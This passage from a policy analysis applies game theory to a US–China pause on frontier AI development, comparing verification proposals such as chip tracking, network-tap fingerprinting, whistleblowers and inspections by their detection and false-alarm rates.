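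The model also assumes that every finding is true. If compliant countries had a 10% chance of a false alarm that restarted the race, both bounds would tighten and the limit would come at about month 8.

As in the basic game, mutual racing remains an equilibrium however strong the monitoring is. At 0.04 findings per month, a country will comply only if it is at least about 64% confident that its rival will too. To keep the required confidence at that level as the window shrinks, the countries would have to end the pause after about 12 months instead of 18.9. If trust fails, a strong inspectorate can also leave both countries worse off than a weak one. At 0.04, monitoring would have reduced each country's payoff by 1.08 before racing began, leaving it with −0.08.

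A follower may gain nothing by catching up with a frozen rival. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader's frozen position. But if the leader then restarts on schedule after 36 months, the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first because its research is much faster. The 12-month window is right only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could immediately put its better models to military use. Otherwise the leader has more time than that.

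A harder problem is whether a country would go back to racing after it caught the other cheating. With the other payoffs unchanged, waiting becomes better than racing once the chance of catastrophe in a race exceeds about 53%. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that a race after a failed deal would be much faster and more dangerous than one without a deal, because of the chips built up in the meantime. The AI Futures Project has the same worry about its own proposal. A more dangerous race gives both countries a stronger reason to keep the pause, but it also makes the threat to restart less credible, and without a credible threat even perfect detection would not deter cheating.

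Gan's simulation gives a more optimistic picture of later races, because both countries learn about safety during the pause. It sets the chance of catastrophe in an immediate race at 80%, twice the figure in the payoff table. At that risk, the leader would rather let a breakout succeed than race in response, so no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout at first. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough for the leader's threat to race to work as a deterrent. At the standard price of monitoring, the pause can then hold only until month 10.4.

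## Layered verification proposals of 2025 and 2026

Gan's model reduces monitoring to a single number, the rate at which findings arrive. Several recent proposals describe the equipment and people that could produce those findings. They combine different checks because each has known weaknesses. The checks that could start soonest would also expose the most secrets, while most of those that protect secrets still need years of work.

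### Four proposals

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Verifiers have to confirm that declared computing work matches the operator's description and follows the rules. They also have to rule out undeclared work in known data centres or on hidden chips.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, network taps that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. In principle, any one layer could verify compliance alone if states built it fully. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware layers until there is substantial further research.

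In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately choose assumptions that make verification hard: developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, and treaties may have to cover secret military uses. Under these assumptions, they judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme needs special hardware in every data centre, plus one jointly checked data centre that can process secret data without revealing it.

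Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also find that most of the technology needs years of research. They point out that access can often replace the technology, since a state that lets inspectors walk through its data centres needs fewer sophisticated devices.

Plan A, set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is the most ambitious of the four. It would have the United States and China delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Any data centre that trains AI would publish the size of its training runs and be able to prove what code it was running. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) says the plan aims to track 98.5% of chips and that the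 verification technology would take one to two years to develop.

### What each check finds and exposes

| Check | What it can find | What it exposes | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Chips missing from the declared stock | How much computing power a state has, and where | Could start now, given access |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared equipment or work | Potentially almost everything on the site | Could start now, given access |
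| Workload checks | Work that differs from the declaration | Little, if the secure facility holds | Designs and early research |
| Hardware attestation (reports from the chips themselves) | Chips that have moved, or forbidden work | A rough location, or selected records | Basic features exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Satellite images | Large sites and new construction | Little that rivals can't already see | In use |
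| Whistleblowers | Anything that staff know about | Whatever the person discloses | Could start with little preparation |

Nobody appears to have published measured detection or false-alarm rates for these checks against a state that is trying to cheat. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective any of the three personnel layers is. The examples below therefore use assumed rates.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips at each site and install cameras to check that none leave. Alternatively, servers around the world could locate the chips by sending them coded signals and timing the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. But a cheat who extracts the chip's secret key can make another device answer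 in its place.

**Workloads.** Knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it computes. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to check this after the fact:

1. Taps on every data cable into or out of a cluster compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The operator keeps the data, and the inspectors keep only the codes.
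3. The inspectors later pick some records at random, and the operator must produce data that matches the codes.
4. A secure facility checks this data and reveals only whether it is consistent with the declaration.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a fuller design in which each side re-runs the work on computers it trusts and the two compare results, so neither has to trust the other's chips.

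Re-running a random sample of records is an efficient way to check them. If a data centre produces 100,000 records a month and a forbidden run would falsify 1,000 of them, re-running 100 randomly chosen records gives a 63% chance of including at least one false record.

More re-runs also produce more false alarms, because two chips can round the same calculation differently. If one honest record in 1,000 fails to match, an honest operator has a 10% chance of at least one mismatch in 100 re-runs and a 63% chance in 1,000. The chance of catching a cheat with 1,000 re-runs is nearly 100%, but if every mismatch restarts the race, the extra re-runs cut an honest party's payoff in the basic game from 2.36 to 1.55.

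*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) may remove this source of error. It shows that software can predict and reproduce the chips' rounding exactly, so truthful records should match every time. But the result applies to the outputs of finished models, and verifying training is a separate problem. A comment on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute* suggests verifying finished models first and, until training checks are ready, auditing new models after they are trained, though that could easily be too late for a cap on training.

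These designs are not yet ready to use. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a plain account of Cankaya's system, stresses that many pieces need extensive work. Scher and Thiergart describe the simpler option of limiting the bandwidth between small groups of chips. Chips training a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while answering customers' questions requires exchanging very little. A group of 128 chips with a slow outside connection could therefore serve customers but not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to check the connections but wouldn't need to see any code.

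AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that simple verification methods are enough. Inspectors would work on site alongside a company's staff, question them, examine the hardware, and use AI agents to search the company's data for violations. This would probably make a forbidden run at a declared site very hard to hide. It would also let a rival's inspectors read research files, which is about as much exposure as any proposal involves.

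Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to the six layers. An image can show a large building and its cooling equipment, but not what the chips inside are doing. Satellites would be more useful if forbidden runs needed huge sites. They may still need them, since the largest decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of leading models, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

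A whistleblower can report a violation at any site, including a hidden one. If 200 people know about a secret run and each has an independent 0.2% chance of reporting it in time, the chance of at least one report is 33%, just above the deterrence threshold of 32%. With 50 people, it is 10%. A government that picks loyal staff and watches them closely could reduce the chance further.

### Combining six weak layers

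Suppose each of six layers has a 30% chance of detecting a violation within the response window and a 3% chance of raising a false alarm, and that their errors are independent. The table uses the payoffs of the basic game, in which a confirmed alarm restarts the race.

| What counts as a confirmed alarm | Detection | False alarms | Detection needed to deter | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
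| An alarm from the only layer | 30% | 3% | 34% | No |
| An alarm from any of six layers | 88% | 17% | 43% | Yes |
| Alarms from at least two of six | 58% | 1.2% | 33% | Yes |
| Alarms from at least three of six | 26% | 0.05% | 32% | No |
| An alarm from any of six, then an inspection that confirms it | 79% | 0.8% | 32% | Yes |

Six layers that are each too weak to deter anyone can work well together, depending on how many alarms negotiators require as proof of a violation. If one alarm is enough, honest parties face a false accusation in one period out of six. If three are required, the six layers together still deter nobody.

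The last row assumes that an inspection confirms 90% of true alarms and 5% of false ones. It gives the best combination of high detection and few false alarms, as long as the inspection finishes in time. Honest parties would still face an inspection in 17% of periods.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the taps and the power sensors both rely on the operator's list of chips, leaving a chip off the list defeats both.

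### Chips missing from the list

Hidden chips are the hardest test for these designs, as undeclared buildings were for nuclear safeguards. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared compute from the scope of their network taps. If a state makes a forbidden run on hidden chips, the three hardware layers detect nothing. When an inspection requires two alarms, the chance of detection then falls from 58% to 22%, below the threshold for deterrence. When one alarm is enough, it falls from 79% to 59%, which still deters cheating. The one-alarm rule works only if inspectors can enter the suspected site, which they could not do in North Korea.

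Plan A includes an estimate of how much AI compute China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began a year before the deal. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the estimate as 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with 80% confidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-class chips, before allowing for the chance that someone finds them later. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, these chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, more than 400 times the EU's threshold.

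Tracking 98.5% of chips could leave enough untracked chips for a very large training run. The Plan A team replies that algorithms spread to secret projects but compute doesn't. Plan A therefore slows progress in algorithms and lets lawful compute keep growing, so a secret project falls further behind. That defence is reasonable for Plan A but weaker for a full pause like Gan's, because a secret project with 1% of the world's chips can eventually overtake a rival that has paused.

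The chips in ordinary phones and laptops are a smaller worry for now. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could commandeer in secret. If production of consumer devices roughly doubled, the plan would call for considering whether to limit it or redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI.

### Deciding what to do about an alarm

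*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A details how governments would see each other's compute but gives no procedures for making decisions. This gap is serious because the deterrence threshold depends on what happens to a party that gets caught.

Plan A does include one powerful response, which is to halt the chips. Its data centres would eventually have cryptographic controls that let either China or the United States do this at any time, with cruder switches until the technology is ready. A halt could stop a forbidden run before it finished, so detecting the run late would still be useful. It would also avoid a weakness in Gan's model, where the only punishment is a dangerous race that the other side may not want to start.

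But if one government can use a switch alone, it can immediately shut down lawful work over a false alarm or an unrelated quarrel. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification tool that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. That would protect honest parties, though the suspected party would have to be denied a veto. Neither version of the switch stops hidden chips that lack the controls.

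In his 2026 essay on arms control and AI, Daley recommends that the parties agree in advance on graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or suspending access to each other's markets. An unexplained alarm might lead first to a request for records and then to a visit within days. Lost market access or the end of the agreement would follow only after a confirmed violation. Each step takes time, so the whole sequence has to fit within the response window.

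### How a better monitor can prevent a deal

Daley argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Suppose two states agree to declare all large training runs and share records of chip use. AI tools that make it easier to find a hidden run in those records also make it easier to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. A state that fears this will share less, so its rival will be less sure that the state is complying and will demand more access.

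Suppose that handing over all the requested records would give a 64% chance of detecting a violation but would expose secrets worth 2.4 in the payoffs of the basic game, and that both figures are proportional to the share of records handed over. Each state must then hand over at least half of its records to reach the 32% detection threshold. Neither will hand over more than about 62%, because the agreement is worth 1.5 to each. They can agree on any share between these limits, but no deal would be possible if the minimum exceeded the maximum.

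Suppose that better analysis raises the detection figure to 80% and the damage to 4.0. Each state then needs to hand over only 40% of its records, but neither will hand over more than 37.5%, so no deal is possible. This happens because the damage grew faster than the detection figure. If the damage had risen to only 2.8, the acceptable range would have widened, with a lower limit of 40% and an upper limit of about 54%. Daley shows that better analysis can narrow the room for agreement, but whether it does so in practice depends on figures that nobody has measured.

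States can't easily solve this by promising not to analyse the records too closely. A rival might store them and study them years later with better tools, and a cautious state will assume that it will. Daley proposes what he calls filterability, which means that the monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what the system collected and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state.

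Cryptographic techniques described in Lawfare may help by letting one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another party without showing the data. Managed access serves a similar purpose in physical inspections by letting the host cover sensitive equipment if it finds another way to answer the inspectors' question. In the example with better analysis, a filter that halved the damage without reducing detection would let states hand over up to 75% of their records and make the deal possible again.

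Domestic politics can also lead a government to demand more proof. During the test-ban debates, some opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity. This was possible, but the evader would have had to find the right geology, build the cavity in secret and contain the radioactivity. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to cite far-fetched ways of cheating too.

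### Whether AI is more like missiles or medicine

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, on whom Daley draws, use two factors to explain why some technologies are easier to control than others. The first is how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses. When the uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors need to look more closely. The second is how widely a country uses the technology, since inspectors who look closely at something used everywhere will also learn about much else.

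Missiles in fixed silos are easy to recognise from outside. Biotechnology is much harder, because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant may hold valuable trade secrets. Daley places the largest AI clusters between the two. Outsiders can find these big industrial sites, but a single cluster may serve customers, researchers and the armed forces.

*The Manhattan Trap*, a 2024 paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, applies the same two tests and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Katzke and Futerman accept that controlling AI in general is unlikely to work, but they expect a superintelligence project to stand out from ordinary AI work because it would need the very largest data centres and the economy would not yet depend on it. They concede that distributed training or much better algorithms could change this. Harack and colleagues assume both, so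 their design also covers small data centres.

### How good verification has to be

*The Manhattan Trap* also disputes how much verification is needed. It argues that racing to superintelligence risks war, loss of control of the AI, and the collapse of democratic checks on whoever controls it. States that understood this would each want to keep an agreement if the other did, so they would face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

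In the paper's example, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one cheats, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, the paper's table gives the 2 to the wrong side, but its argument needs these values.) A state that believes its rival will cooperate with probability p should cooperate too if

10p ≥ 2p + (1 − p),

which means that p must be at least 1/9, or about 11%.

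With stakes like these, even a poor monitor can be useful. If a state is 80% confident that its rival is complying, and its monitor detects 60% of violations with a 10% false-alarm rate, an alarm lowers the state's confidence to 40%. That is still well above 11%, so the state can keep cooperating while it investigates. Katzke and Futerman think verification might mainly establish initial trust, which would then grow as both sides kept the agreement.

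Whether they are right depends on what governments believe about the danger. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe after a breakout at 20%. If it were above 34%, a breakout would be worth less than a mutual pause, and neither side would gain by cheating, even without monitoring. Both governments would have to believe the risk was that high, and each would have to know that the other believed it. President Trump's insistence on staying ahead of China suggests that Washington does not see the race this way. Until it does, negotiators would be unwise to rely on less monitoring than the deterrence threshold requires.

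### Starting with a smaller promise

Since inspections could begin long before the hardware is ready, governments might introduce an agreement in stages. This is risky if the first stage combines a full pause with only weak monitoring, because the parties would pay for checks that deter nobody. A smaller promise is easier to enforce if it reduces the temptation to cheat by more than it reduces the benefit of the agreement.

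Suppose the first stage only requires states to declare large training runs. If this gives each side half the benefit of a pause (0.75 instead of 1.5) and a fifth of the gain from cheating (0.14 instead of 0.7), the deterrence threshold falls from 32% to 16%. If both fell by half, the threshold would stay at 32%. Daley sees declarations as most plausible when neither side expects a temporary lead to last. A side that thinks a short lead could be decisive has far more to gain from hiding a run.

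The two sides could test their equipment together before they agree on any limit. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban treaty's verification system. Daley thinks an AI version would need much shorter cycles and could begin with unofficial or separate national exercises. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in August 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

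An agreement also needs review dates, because the response window shrinks as compute grows. In Gan's pause, monitoring that starts with a 45% chance of detecting a violation would stop deterring cheating after about 15 months. New verification hardware could take a year or more to build and install, so the parties would need to decide on the upgrade within the first three months. The layered system with follow-up inspections, which starts with a 79% chance of detection, would keep deterring cheating until the response window shrinks to about three months.
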